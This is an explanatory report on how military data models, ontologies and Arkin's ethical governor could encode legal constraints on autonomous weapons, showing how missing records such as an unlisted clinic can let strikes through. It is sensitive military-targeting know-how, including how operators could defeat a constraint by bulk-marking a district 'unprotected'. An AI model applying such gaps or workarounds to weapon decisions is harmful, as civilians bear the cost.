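Software at the gateway between two armies' systems can check data passing through against a rule and reject, for example, a record that lists a hill as hostile. A weapon constraint would be a machine-checkable rule of the same form, so the idea is not unusual. But these rules only compare entries with one another, so they cannot detect that a farmer has been wrongly recorded as hostile.

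### The source and age of a report

The model's reporting-data table records the age and source of each entry, which is item 9 on the list of legal facts. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, includes the table's fields in its *Shared Operational Picture Exchange Services (SOPES) Information Exchange Data Model (IEDM)* (2009), a beta specification built on JC3IEDM. One code grades the source's reliability and another grades the accuracy of the content, so staff can record that a reliable analyst has sent a doubtful report. Other fields give the reporting organisation, the type of source, the time of the report, and the start and end of the period for which the information holds.

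Two smaller fields are also relevant to the law. One records whether a figure comes from a count of objects, which would distinguish "four adults, counted" from "about four adults". The other records whether the data belong to an exercise.

The same specification can record the missing link between the officer's summary and the drone analyst's report. It treats documents as references, and another table links one reference to another and records the kind of relationship. A published data model has therefore had a field since 2009 for the pedigree that guards against double counting, though a busy officer still has to fill it in.

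### What drops out between systems

Schmitt (2005), in *Integration of the MIP Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model*, described the problems that arise when armies connect their own systems to a common data model. The paper covers JC3IEDM's direct predecessor, but the problems come from translation in general. Schmitt writes that the exchange inevitably loses information where a national model and the exchange model differ in expressive power. Some national systems also can't handle every field they receive, even though the sender may be relying on the recipient to read it. He proposes that software should at least display unsupported entries in some generic way. A person could then read them, but a weapon constraint looking for a particular field would not find it.

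Records can also lose their identity. Each has a key of 15 or 18 digits, made up of a country prefix, a system prefix and a running number. When a report enters a national network through one gateway and leaves through another, the second gateway issues a new key if the national software has not kept the old one. All other armies then receive it as a new report. Schmitt adds that if the original report arrives as well, the gateway cannot recognise the two as the same. One sighting of a tube then becomes two, even though no officer has written a careless summary.

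The clinic may not be included in the exchanged data. Schmitt explains that the model leaves out information with no definite military relevance. Roads, bridges, police stations and government offices are stored in each army's own digital maps, because there is too much of this material to copy to everyone and nobody can decide in advance which of it will matter. When a commander changes something on the map, such as marking a bridge as destroyed, the software has to copy that object into the exchange. Receiving software then has to match the object against its own map within some tolerance, because two armies' coordinates for the same road differ slightly and the road would otherwise appear twice on the screen.

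This design is sensible for sharing a picture of enemy units but awkward for a weapon constraint. An ordinary clinic counts as background until somebody sees a military reason to record it, so two allied weapons could have different clinics on their maps of the same compound.

### The MIP Information Model

JC3IEDM grew so large that it became hard to maintain. Gerz counts 149 entities in an early version and 273 in version 3.0.2, and lists updating and deleting information among the model's well-known problems. According to the Norwegian defence research establishment, FFI (2013), a major restructuring took place in 2010, and the first version of JC3IEDM's successor, the MIP Information Model (MIM), followed in 2012.

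The Multilateral Interoperability Programme states on its site that the MIM, the successor to JC3IEDM, embodies all of JC3IEDM's operational concepts. The MIM does not prescribe how systems exchange the data. According to Systematic, a software company that sells command systems, earlier versions of the MIP specification relied on one huge interface that copied data from one database to another, while the current version, MIP 4, has many small interfaces, each with its own extract from the MIM. A field can therefore exist in the MIM and still be absent from the interface through which a given weapon gets its data. The programme's *Welcome to MIM World!* announced version 5.3 of the MIM for autumn 2025, and the programme already keeps a list of open issues for 5.4.

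The programme gives access to the MIM on request, but users may not pass on details without permission, which complicates outside review of any constraint built on it. NATO's procurement papers do make some of the model's content public. The NCI Agency's *INTEL-FS Spiral 2* (2023), a 1,798-page data dictionary for NATO intelligence software, takes some of its definitions from MIM 5.1.

The dictionary's level of detail is uneven. It has at least twenty codes for hardened aircraft shelters, several with dimensions, and eleven entries for hair colour, but its eight entries for hostility have no definitions.

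### Seven identities

The hostility entries are "undefined" and the seven standard identities that NATO forces use. The table gives their usual military meaning in plain words.

| Identity | Usual meaning | How the pickup might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet | The drone has just found it |
| Unknown | Somebody has evaluated it and could not identify it | The analyst can't tell whose it is |
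| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by behaviour or origin | It left a friendly base an hour ago |
| Friend | Belongs to one's own or an allied force | Its crew answers on the right radio channel |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | A known plumber owns it |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile, judging by behaviour or origin | A man carries a long tube from it |
| Hostile | Belongs to an opposing force or group and adds to the threat | Troops saw its crew fire a mortar |

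None of the seven labels means "civilian", "wounded" or "surrendering". Civilians could appear as neutral, unknown or suspect, and a civilian who supports the enemy politically might well be labelled hostile. An enemy medic or a surrendering enemy soldier still belongs to the opposing force, so an operator may leave the label unchanged.

Commanders use rules of engagement to decide whether anyone may fire on a hostile object. JC3IEDM stores these rules in a separate table from hostility, and they can change from one mission to the next while the object's label stays the same. Whether a hostile object is a lawful target is a separate legal question. A constraint that treated `hostility = hostile` as permission to fire would merge three decisions that armies normally keep apart.

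A record lacks an identity if its identity field holds "pending", "unknown" or "undefined", or if the field is empty, which is possible because the NCI Agency makes it optional. The difference matters for the legal presumption in favour of civilians. "Unknown" means that somebody looked and could not decide, which is doubt in the sense of Article 50(1). An empty field may mean only that the operator did not have time to fill it in. A programmer who wants the presumption to work has to write the rule for all four cases.

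### People, groups and medical units

The NCI Agency's dictionary has a longer list for groups without formal organisation, which includes civilian convoys, displaced persons, local inhabitants, journalists and medical groups, as well as insurgents, foreign fighters and criminal gangs. Several of these categories would help with distinction. For example, a rule that blocked any attack on a "medical group" would be easy to write.

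The category field in a group record is optional, so staff can save the record without it. Every group record, whatever its category, has fields for linking it to a candidate target or a target. The form lets a user nominate a medical group as a target in the same way as an insurgent group, so any prohibition has to come from a separate rule.

The dictionary has a class for vehicles and other equipment, apart from launchers, that support ballistic missile operations, and "ambulance" is one of its permitted types. A constraint that treated everything in the missile branch as a military objective would therefore allow an attack on an ambulance. To prevent this, the constraint would have to check the equipment type, which is recorded one level further down.

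For individuals, JC3IEDM has a person-status record alongside its hostility record. The clearest examples of the values such a record could hold come from how armed forces track their own people. U.S. Department of Defense personnel offices can list a service member as present for duty, missing, a hospital patient, a deserter or a prisoner of war, among other statuses. The department's casualty categories include "wounded in action" and "interned". Its *Geneva Convention Category* field sorts personnel who might be captured into five categories of prisoner treatment, with a sixth value for "non-protected personnel".

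Terms for hors de combat status already exist in military databases and are used daily. Personnel offices can fill in these fields because they have names, ranks, hospital admissions and staff whose job is to ask. Nobody has such records on the four men at the compound. A programmer could add "surrendering" to the permitted values for unidentified people in an afternoon, but that would not help anyone observe whether the men in the courtyard were surrendering.

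Map symbols record even less. Carmenta's *MIL-STD-2525C Appendix E SIDC identifiers*, documentation for mapping software, sets out part of the code behind the US military's standard symbols. In that appendix, one position in the code identifies the subject, such as an individual or a non-military group. The next gives its condition as planned, present, fully capable, damaged, destroyed or full to capacity. These conditions suit a bridge or a hospital better than a person who is surrendering.

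### Fixed sites

Because a clinic or a compound doesn't move, intelligence staff can build up a file on it over years. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has kept such files in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and has been developing the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace it. Full field lists for the two aren't public, but NATO documents show some of the structure.

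The central field in a NATO status report on a site is the Basic Encyclopedia number. According to the NCI Agency, the agencies that maintain US military databases issue these numbers, which exist for a very large number of significant installations around the world. The NCI Agency advises analysts to use the number as the record's key so that partners don't create several mismatched records for one place. The report also has fields for address, country, alternative names, location, hostility, source and a written summary. Only a few fields, such as the key and the metadata, are compulsory, so an analyst can save a valid report without a location, a source or the site's present use.

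These reports can repeat old information under a new date, because an analyst can start a new report from an earlier one. The instructions for the summary field tell the analyst to remove or update text that is out of date. But if a barracks became a clinic three years ago and the analyst doesn't know it, the new report will have this week's date and still describe the building as a barracks. For MIDB's predecessor, US guidance assigned responsibility for order-of-battle and airfield entries by command region, so how current an entry was also depended on how much attention the responsible office could give it.

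A weapon constraint can easily apply a no-strike rule to places that have an encyclopedia number. But a clinic 60 metres from a targeted compound may not have one, because nobody considered it a significant installation.

### American and commercial vocabularies

The United States has another vocabulary alongside the MIP's, the National Information Exchange Model, which began as a way for government bodies to share data and has a military operations domain. NIEMOpen's *Military Operations* describes the domain as a catalogue of data components for exchanges between the Defense Department and its partners, covering areas from logistics to the application of force. Part of the military content is open only to authenticated users. The Joint Staff manages the domain, and a Defense Department instruction names the model as the preferred solution for giving exchanged data a shared meaning. A US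 weapon in a coalition may therefore have to translate between at least two official vocabularies, and Gerz and colleagues warn that such mappings are mostly incomplete and imprecise.

Companies that sell battlefield software publish their own schemas. Picogrid, whose code library lets developers publish objects and watch tracks and detections, documents a field called "affiliation" with fifteen permitted values. Seven are the standard identities, five are exercise versions of them, two are "joker" and "faker", and the last is "none specified". In exercises, a joker is a friendly unit playing a suspect, and a faker is a friendly unit playing an enemy.

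This list closely resembles the official ones, and the seven values they share are simple to translate, but the NATO dictionary has no entry for "faker", a friendly unit playing an enemy in an exercise. A programmer who maps "faker" to "hostile" labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy. The safe mapping is "friend" with an exercise flag, like the one in JC3IEDM's reporting data, but the receiving software has to read the flag.

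Picogrid defines the field more precisely than its name suggests: it classifies an entity's relationship to the reporting party. A militia can be a friend to one member of a coalition and a suspect to another, so "friend" means little in a record shared between countries unless the record also identifies the reporter.

None of the fifteen values refers to a person's legal status, which is unsurprising because the field is also used for trucks, boats and aircraft. A company could add a separate field for civilians in its next release, but finding someone to fill it in would be harder.

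### The pickup as a record

The invented record below combines fields from JC3IEDM, the NATO dictionary and the specification built on JC3IEDM. It shows what a well-run unit might have entered by 14:10, five minutes after the drone filmed the four men going into the compound. The rows follow the nine facts the legal rules require.

| Fact the rules need | Nearest field | Entry | State |
|---|---|---|---|
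| 1. Status of each person | Hostility, tracks 18 to 21 | Suspect | Filled, but answers another question |
| | Group category | | Empty |
| 2. Current conduct | Action | Man carries tube into compound, 14:05 | Filled |
| | Direct part in hostilities | | No such field |
| 3. Surrender or injury | Person status | | Empty |
| 4. Use of each object | Object type, tube | Light mortar | Filled, uncertain |
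| | Record for the clinic | | No record in the exchange |
| 5. Civilians present | Number of people in the compound | 4, from a count | Filled, incomplete |
| 6. Expected harm | Effect on bystanders | | No such field |
| 7. Expected advantage | High-payoff target | | Empty |
| 8. Alternatives | Other targets or weapons | | No such field |
| 9. Age and source | Reporting time, source type, reliability | 14:05, drone video, usually reliable | Filled |
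| | End of validity | | Empty |

Sensors can supply most of the filled rows, and item 9 is the best recorded. The count of four is accurate for the men the drone saw arrive, but it omits anyone already behind the wall. A constraint that uses only this number will be applied as if the compound held four people.

The two rows on harm and advantage are close to, but not the same as, what military staff already estimate. *Appendix E* of a US Army data dictionary defines an effect estimate as a unit's judgement of how effective an action is in achieving its aim. Staff could use it to record how likely a strike is to destroy the tube. The people in the clinic are not part of the aim, so their deaths would not lower the estimate. For advantage, the NCI Agency's dictionary defines a "high-payoff target" as one whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of a friendly course of action.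 Each such record has to name the course of action, which fits the legal idea that advantage depends on the attacker's plan. But the record only classifies the target, so a constraint would have no measure of advantage to weigh against expected deaths.

The effect of an empty field on a constraint depends on how the programmer words the rule. This record will never trigger `refuse if person_status = surrendering`, because the field is blank even if the men are surrendering. The rule `refuse unless person_status = active` will refuse here and at almost every other compound, since hardly anyone fills in that field for strangers. The missing clinic is worse, because a rule that searches the exchange for protected sites within 100 metres gets an empty list, just as it would if the nearest clinic were in the next town.

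## What does an ontology add, and what can it conclude from missing facts?

The search for protected sites near the compound found nothing because nobody had recorded the clinic. Using an ontology would not have filled in the missing record, but software that uses one can derive further facts from those people have recorded. It also treats missing facts differently from how most database queries do.

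A database schema defines which tables and fields exist and which values they accept. An ontology consists of statements about the things the data describes. Suppose a designer wants to specify that every medical unit has a commander. Database software applies this as a rule about records and rejects a medical unit whose commander field is empty. Ontology software treats it as a statement about medical units, so it accepts the same record and infers that the unit has a commander who isn't identified in the data.

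The program that draws such conclusions is a reasoner. Engineers mostly write ontologies in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. For the pickup scene, a designer might start from the two definitions that make every clinic specially protected, and add an axiom, a statement that the reasoner takes as given:

`anything within 100 m of something SpeciallyProtected is a RestrictedTarget`

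Once staff have entered building_9 as a clinic and recorded that compound_4 is within 100 metres of it, the reasoner concludes that compound_4 is a restricted target. If a lawyer later decides that blood banks need the same treatment as clinics, one new axiom covers every blood bank on file. A mistaken axiom also applies to every entry it covers, so a wrong one about the missile branch of the NATO dictionary would mislabel every ambulance in that branch.

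A reasoner can also find contradictions if the axioms state which facts conflict. If the ontology has an axiom that nobody is both a combatant and a civilian, the record becomes inconsistent when one unit enters a man as a combatant and another enters him as a civilian. Without that axiom, the record can contain both entries and remain consistent.

### The American baseline

Two systems can exchange conclusions of this kind only if "medical unit" means the same thing in both. Mandrick and Smith argue in *Philosophical foundations of intelligence collection and analysis* that statistical methods can't integrate separate stores of intelligence data without a shared framework for what the data are about. For example, a program might match the "clinic" columns in two databases without determining whether the word means a building built as a clinic or one where doctors are working today.

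According to CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data*, two councils of US defence and intelligence data officials chartered a joint working group in April 2023. They followed its recommendations in a memorandum of 25 January 2024, which made Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) and the Common Core Ontologies the baseline standards for formal ontologies in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. CUBRC, a research company, began the Common Core in 2010 with intelligence funding and published it in 2017. Gambini (2024), writing for the University at Buffalo, where the philosopher Barry Smith leads the work on BFO, reports that engineering projects in all these agencies will rely on BFO. The decision covers only formal ontologies, and a tracker or an ordinary database can still work without one.

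BFO is a top-level ontology, a small set of classes meant to cover everything. It first divides things into continuants, which persist through time, and occurrents, which unfold over time, so the pickup is a continuant and its drive to the compound is an occurrent. Further down, it separates qualities, dispositions and roles. In *Comparing Information Exchange Standard and Basic Formal Ontology Design Patterns* (2025), Bailey, Beverley and colleagues explain that salt can lose its solubility, a disposition, only by changing physically, whereas a student who graduates loses a role without any physical change.

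This matters for distinction because being a soldier and being a civilian are both roles in BFO's sense, and either can begin or end without any physical change for a camera to record. A wound does change the body, so the ontology places a wounded man and a deserter in different parts of the hierarchy. This gives a designer some idea of which entries a sensor could supply.

*The Common Core Ontologies*, by Jensen, De Colle and colleagues, sets out further commitments that users accept. They accept that an ontology should describe reality, not people's concepts of it, and that experts are the best evidence about reality but can be wrong. They also accept that an ontology should represent whatever the experts in a field take seriously, without translating it into something else. Every class in the Common Core's eleven modules, which cover subjects such as agents, events, facilities and time,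 must descend from a BFO class.

Users also have to live with a restriction of OWL, whose relations link exactly two things. Steinberg's record of the man with the tube linked a man, a tube, a place and a time. In OWL a designer has to invent an event and attach each of them to it:

`carrying_7 has agent man_3`

`carrying_7 has object tube_1`

`carrying_7 occurs at compound_gate`

`carrying_7 occurs during 14:05`

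Once the ontology includes the event, both vague and exact reports can refer to it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a truck that one report places in Baghdad at 8:42 p.m. and another places there "on the evening of" the same day. If both reports describe the same event, the designer links 8:42 p.m. to that evening, and the reports are consistent.

The modules also separate information from the thing that carries it. The drone analyst's report and the officer's summary would be two carriers, and a designer could record that both came from a single sighting. Jensen and colleagues consider carriers crucial for tracing where data came from but do not require users to track them.

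Facts that stay the same are harder to represent. The Common Core has a class for them, "stasis", but according to Jensen and colleagues, its developers have no clear pattern for what takes part in one. A man's surrender that continues from 14:05 to 14:25 would be a stasis. Determining whether he is still surrendering at 14:25 is an example of the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an event leaves unchanged.

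Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a different standard, IES4. It treats a person as a region of space and time extending from birth to death, and Bailey and colleagues explain that changes belong to temporal slices of that region. Either standard could record that a man was a fighter from two o'clock to ten past. An American record would have one man who gains and loses the role of fighter, while a British one would have a slice of the man that is a fighter for those ten minutes. The paper by Bailey and colleagues is a first attempt at mapping between the two standards.

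### Civilians and churches in the Common Core

A constraint on attacks would need the class of civilians most. The agent module of the Common Core Ontologies defines the class Enemy Person in logic as a person who bears some enemy role. If staff enter that role for man_3, a reasoner will put him in the class. The class Civilian Role has only an English definition, a role that someone has because they are not part of an armed force or a police force, and a reasoner cannot use it.

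The module's wording also departs from the law. Under Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, police belong to the armed forces only if the state has incorporated them, so an ordinary policeman is a civilian in law but not in the module. The module describes an armed force as an organisation that furthers a government's policies and defends it. On a literal reading, that excludes an insurgent militia, so its fighters would count as civilians. An axiom based on this wording would carry both errors into the conclusions drawn from it.

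The merged file of the Common Core Ontologies defines many facilities by what they were designed for. A church is "designed for Christian worship and prayer", a grocery store is designed to sell food, and a military base is designed to shelter military equipment and personnel. Present use also matters under Article 52, but by these definitions a church full of ammunition is still a church, and a barracks where doctors now treat patients is still a barracks. BFO can represent present use as a role, which a building can take on without changing physically, but staff would have to enter the role separately and a constraint would have to check for it.

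The agent module also has classes for rules. A "Process Prohibition" is a regulation that prohibits some process and must be issued by somebody with authority. Staff could therefore record a no-strike order as a prohibition on attacking building_9. The ontology only describes the order, so another program has to read it and hold the weapon back. Work on the Mission Execution Ontology, an OWL vocabulary for robots' missions, has addressed this link between description and enforcement.

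The developers deliberately gave the Common Core few axioms. For example, Jensen and colleagues note that nothing in it links a person to a weight, so users who don't care about weight needn't record it. Users may add their own axioms. The developers check each release for contradictions with the reasoner HermiT, but with few axioms there is little that could conflict. A weapon designer who adopts the Common Core gets shared terms but still has to encode nearly all the legal rules.

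### Ontologies of situations

None of this yet describes a situation. Christopher Matheus, Mieczyslaw Kokar and Kenneth Baclawski published a core ontology for situation awareness in 2003, for designers to extend with classes for their own field. *The Challenge*, a web page from Kokar's company VIStology, lists the ontology's basic classes as situation, object, relation, attribute, event, goal and rule. Goals are included because there are too many relations to track them all. The four men are related by "arrived with", "taller than", "downwind of" and countless other relations. *SAWA* (Matheus, Kokar and colleagues, 2005) calls the general problem of tracking relations intractable unless a user narrows it.

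In SAWA, the Situation Awareness Assistant, an operator named a relation to watch, such as "has a supply line" for all friendly units, and the program selected the rules and data relevant to it. One rule classed a region as suppliable if it had a supply station and was under friendly control, and others extended this along passable roads to the next region. When a road changed hands, the program reported which units had lost their supply line, a relation that no sensor measures. The designer of a weapon constraint could likewise name "protected site within 100 metres of the target" as a relation to watch.

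The developers wrote the demonstration's input by hand, as snapshots from a simulator. VIStology acknowledges that every relation came out with a certainty of 1.0 and that the paper has no accuracy figures.

The same researchers later wrote the Situation Theory Ontology, which they published in 2009. Its model is situation theory, which the logicians Jon Barwise and John Perry began and Keith Devlin developed. Its unit of information is the infon, which already appeared in Steinberg's version with a probability attached. The original has a polarity in that place: 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it does not. For the pickup, two infons might be:

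`≪carries, man_3, tube_1, compound_gate, 14:05, 1≫`

`≪is_clinic, building_9, 14:05, 0≫`

The first infon records that the man carried the tube. The second records that building_9 was not a clinic at that time, which someone must have established. VIStology says that a polarity of 0 is "an assertion, not an absence". If nobody has checked whether building_9 was a clinic, the record contains neither the infon with polarity 1 nor the one with polarity 0.

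A situation "supports" the infons that hold in it. Because it is only part of the world, it can leave a question open. The scene in the drone's footage supports the first infon, but it supports neither "a child is in the courtyard" nor its denial, because the drone had no view of the courtyard. A weapon constraint needs all three states (supported, denied and open), and a plain yes-or-no field has only two. A database designer can add the third by allowing the field to be empty, as long as every program that reads it treats "empty" the same way.

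VIStology uses an example from a 2006 paper with the US Army to show how much a threat assessment depends on the other facts on record. A ground sensor reports three wheeled vehicles moving east at 25 kilometres an hour. If the friendly unit only has to hold a bridge 50 kilometres to the west for two more hours, the vehicles are no threat. If the sensor stands on a narrow woodland trail, they are probably motorcycles, and the riders are probably civilians because the enemy has no motorcycle unit. If the civilians have left the area and the eastward road leads to the defended bridge, the vehicles may be a serious threat. The presence and absence of a threat are written as the same infon, with only the last digit changed.

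The reasoner recognises a situation by working out which type the infons fit. The designers write the links between types as axioms, so an auditor can see why the software classified something as an ambush. OWL as they used it could not express every link, so they added if-then rules for the rest. They also admit that OWL's logic only lets the result "resemble situation theory rather than faithfully implement it". VIStology's *Situation Awareness & Command and Control* describes the 2009 paper as a formalisation with no experiment behind it. The paper offers a precise format for describing a scene, but does not show whether a machine can fill it in correctly.

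### Threats and probabilities

*An Ontological Analysis of Threat and Vulnerability* (Little and Rogova, 2006) analyses a threat as a whole with three interrelated parts: intentions, capabilities and opportunities. Steinberg later adopted the same three. The paper relates these parts to the vulnerabilities of whatever is under threat. Treating the three as parts of a threat makes it possible to distinguish a viable threat from a potential one.

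Suppose a designer writes axioms that define a viable threat as one with capability, opportunity and intention, and a merely potential threat as one that lacks at least one of these. The record for the compound has a possible mortar (capability) and a base within its range (opportunity), but no entry for intention. Even with sound axioms, a reasoner cannot derive whether the men are a viable or a merely potential threat, because nobody has recorded whether they have the intention.

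Analysts also disagree about what kind of thing a risk is. In *An Ontological Analysis of Risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, Donato and Barton classify risk as a role and argue against the similar view that it is a disposition. On their view, a risk can arise without any physical change in the thing that carries it.

Standard OWL has no way to say "probably". Paulo Costa and Kathryn Laskey of George Mason University designed PR-OWL to add it. A designer writes fragments of a Bayesian network as templates, with variables in place of names. One might read, with invented figures:

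`P(member(x, armed_group)) = 0.4 if x arrived with a known member, otherwise 0.05`

Software copies the template for each person in the record and joins the copies into one network, so the same template works for any number of people. The production rule marked each of the fighter's three neighbours as part of an armed group. Here, the rule would instead give each neighbour a 0.4 probability of belonging to the group, which later evidence could raise or lower. Researchers have tested ontologies of this sort on simulated data.

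The probabilities have the same difficulties as any Bayesian estimate, and the ontology adds others. *Ontological Considerations for Uncertainty Propagation in High Level Information Fusion* lists the relevance, credibility and weight of the input, the way a system represents uncertainty, and its reasoning technique among the factors that affect uncertainty in situation assessment. Two systems with the same reports could therefore give different probabilities that a man belongs to the group.

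### The clinic without a label

An OWL reasoner follows the open-world assumption, the convention that a fact missing from the record is unknown, not false. It treats the record as a partial description that many different worlds could fit, and it concludes only what is true in all of them. Suppose that an analyst has entered building_9 as a building and given it no type. In some of the worlds that fit this record it is a clinic, and in others it is a carpet shop. Two questions then get the same answer:

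`Is building_9 SpeciallyProtected?` Not provable.

`Is building_9 not SpeciallyProtected?` Not provable.

So its protection is unknown. Now a programmer puts the question to a database with a "protected" column:

`find buildings within 100 m of compound_4 where protected = yes`

If the database returns no rows, a constraint that reads "refuse if the query returns any rows" allows the weapon to fire. The programmer has made the closed-world assumption, that whatever the record lacks is false. This works for an airline's passenger list because the airline creates the facts it records, so someone who isn't on the list has no seat. It is a poor assumption for clinics in a war zone, which exist whether or not anyone has listed them.

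Moving the data into OWL does not remove the mistake. A program that asks the reasoner to list all protected buildings near the compound gets only those the reasoner can prove are protected. Here that list is empty, and the programmer can still read it as "there are none". SPARQL, the standard query language for such data, has an operator that tests whether something is missing from the record. A constraint that uses it on the "protected" label makes the closed-world assumption again, even if the reasoner has already processed the data.

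To prove that building_9 is not protected, the reasoner needs a statement that rules out protection. Staff can enter one directly after a visit, or a designer can supply an axiom such as "no carpet shop is specially protected". The axiom is convenient but dangerous, because a building's recorded type can be out of date. If somebody recorded building_9 as a carpet shop and doctors moved in last month, the reasoner will still prove that it is unprotected. If another unit has since recorded it as a clinic, the reasoner will report a contradiction, which is the better result.

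The same convention affects counts of people. Suppose a record names four men in a compound. OWL does not assume that the list is complete, so a reasoner will not conclude that nobody else is there. It also does not assume that the four names belong to four people, since two tracks might have followed one man. The designer has to declare that the names refer to different people. A database counts rows, so it would report five people if one of the four men had been entered twice through two gateways.

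Treating missing facts as false, as a closed-world system does, can also protect people. Under the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1), a missing record of membership in the enemy's forces counts as false, so the person is treated as a civilian. But if a missing "protected" label also counts as false, a clinic without one is exposed to attack. The designer therefore has to decide how to treat missing information for each kind of fact, according to who would be harmed if the assumption were wrong.

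The presumption that a person is a civilian unless shown otherwise also can't be an OWL axiom. In OWL, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, but the system has to drop this presumption when somebody identifies the person as a soldier. The designer has to put it in a separate layer of rules that can withdraw a conclusion.

### Refusing when a fact is unknown

A constraint can refuse in the unknown case if its author asks for proof of the negative. The two rules below look alike:

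`Rule A: refuse if some building within 100 m is known to be protected`

`Rule B: permit only if every recorded building within 100 m is known to be unprotected`

| What the record holds on building_9 | Is it protected? | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic | Yes, derived | Refuses | Refuses |
| A building, no type | Unknown | Permits | Refuses |
| Unprotected, after a visit | No, as entered | Permits | Permits |
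| No record of the building | The question never arises | Permits | Permits |

Rule B deals with the missing label and still fails on the missing building, which is how the clinic dropped out of the exchange in the first place. The author has to add a condition about the record as a whole:

`Rule C: as rule B, and someone has certified the list of buildings within 100 m as complete`

Under what computer scientists call a local closed world, software may treat a missing fact as false only inside an area that somebody has surveyed. An analyst could certify the area by comparing the list of buildings with recent aerial images. The certificate needs a date, and it covers only whether buildings exist, because aerial images seldom show whether there are patients inside.

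The World Wide Web Consortium also has a language for checking data, the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). A designer can require that every building in the circle have a protection status of "protected" or "unprotected", and the checking program reports each building without one. An OWL reasoner would treat the same requirement as a fact and infer that each building has a status, even if nobody has entered one, as it did with the commander. The two therefore work best in sequence, with the reasoner first deriving that clinics are protected and SHACL then finding the buildings that still have no status. VIStology, which extended SHACL for configuring test equipment, points out that a third party's program can check constraints written in such a language without the vendor's software. For a weapon, that could let a legal reviewer run the checks independently.

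A rule that refuses an attack whenever a fact is unknown will block more attacks where there are more buildings. Suppose that twelve buildings stand within 100 metres of the compound, and staff have established the status of nine in ten buildings in the district. If the unknown buildings are randomly distributed, the chance that all twelve have a known status is 0.9 to the twelfth power, about 0.28. Rule C would then block at least 72 per cent of attacks there, even with no clinic nearby. If staff knew the status of 99 per cent of the district's buildings, the chance would rise to about 0.89. The rule would therefore block very few attacks in open desert, but most attacks in a town until somebody had surveyed nearly every building.

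Some of the refused attacks would have been lawful. If the four men are a mortar crew, refusing the attack leaves the people on the base exposed to their fire. Commanders who often face such refusals may work around the constraint, most easily by entering "unprotected" for a whole district at once. The constraint then permits every attack there, and the record is worse than before, because a blank showed that nobody had checked. Requiring a source for each negative entry makes this harder to do unnoticed.

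Permitting on unknown facts carries a risk that is easy to overlook because the query finds no protected sites. If one in twenty buildings without a type is a clinic or another protected site, and all twelve near the compound lack a type, the chance that at least one is protected is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 0.46, but Rule A treats it as zero.

A designer can also send the unknown cases to a person, so that the constraint returns "permit", "refuse" or "ask". The person can look at the footage again, telephone someone who knows the street or send the second drone, any of which may turn an unknown into a fact. But if seven requests in ten come back as "ask", the operator has a queue and may come to treat the question as a formality. The weapon also needs a default for when the radio link fails, so the designer must still choose between rule A and rule C.

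## How have designers connected such inputs to rules about force?

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor blocks an attack if the software lacks a positive identification of the target, but it blocks an attack near a protected site only if the software knows about the site. Arkin and his students developed it in a three-year project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), covers the legal and mathematical basis of the work and a prototype in MissionLab, the laboratory's robot simulator. The team also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public, and 59 per cent of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical.

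### From sensor to veto

Arkin named the governor after the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever the software selects lethal force, the governor either allows it or substitutes a non-lethal action.

In the design by Arkin's group, the robot's perception software gives each possible target a class and a certainty, for example `(combatant, 0.8)`. Before the mission, people set a certainty threshold for each class. A target counts as "discriminated", meaning reliably identified, only above that threshold. The group did not build this software. They assumed that accurate identification is achievable despite the confusion of battle, and called this a major assumption.

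The design also takes in reports from the Global Information Grid, the US military's project to link its sensors, databases and intelligence in one network. An evidential reasoning component would use these reports to raise or lower the certainty of an identification. The designers had not chosen a method for this but expected it to be probabilistic. At the compound, double counting raised the probability of hostile intent from 0.47 to 0.73, so the choice of method would determine whether the four men pass a threshold of 0.6.

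The governor then turns what it has into logical assertions, such as "target is discriminated", "target is within a kill zone" (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) and "target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these each time the robot proposes an attack, and compares them with its constraints. One constraint in the prototype reads:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

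The constraint is a prohibition, so the attack stops if both parts are true. Its record also names the law behind it, describes the constraint in plain English for the operator, and has a flag that turns it on or off. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement for the current mission go in a short-term store. The designers also intended the flag to record operators' overrides, so a person can switch a prohibition off.

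The governor permits lethal force only if all of the following hold, in this order:

1. People have authorised lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. The target's certainty is above the threshold.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true. An obligation is an instruction to attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
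5. The proportionality step finds a weapon and a release point that cause acceptable harm.

If a constraint stops the attack, the governor reports which one to the operator and to the planning software, which can look for another course. If a previously identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm changes his status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. The algorithm does not specify how the robot would recognize that he has surrendered or is wounded.

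Conditions 2 and 4 require a positive assertion, so a gap in the record stops the attack. Condition 3 works like rule A if the interpreter treats a missing assertion as false, as a plain true-or-false check would.

### The proportionality step

The last step searches for a weapon and a release point. Like the tables that military staff already use to estimate collateral damage, it works from distances and expected effects. The prototype's figures are hypothetical:

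| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Reach against combatants | Reach against non-combatants | Reach against buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The software starts with the most effective weapon. For each release point that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, it adds up the expected casualties and structural damage, then keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's military necessity, it tries the next most effective weapon.

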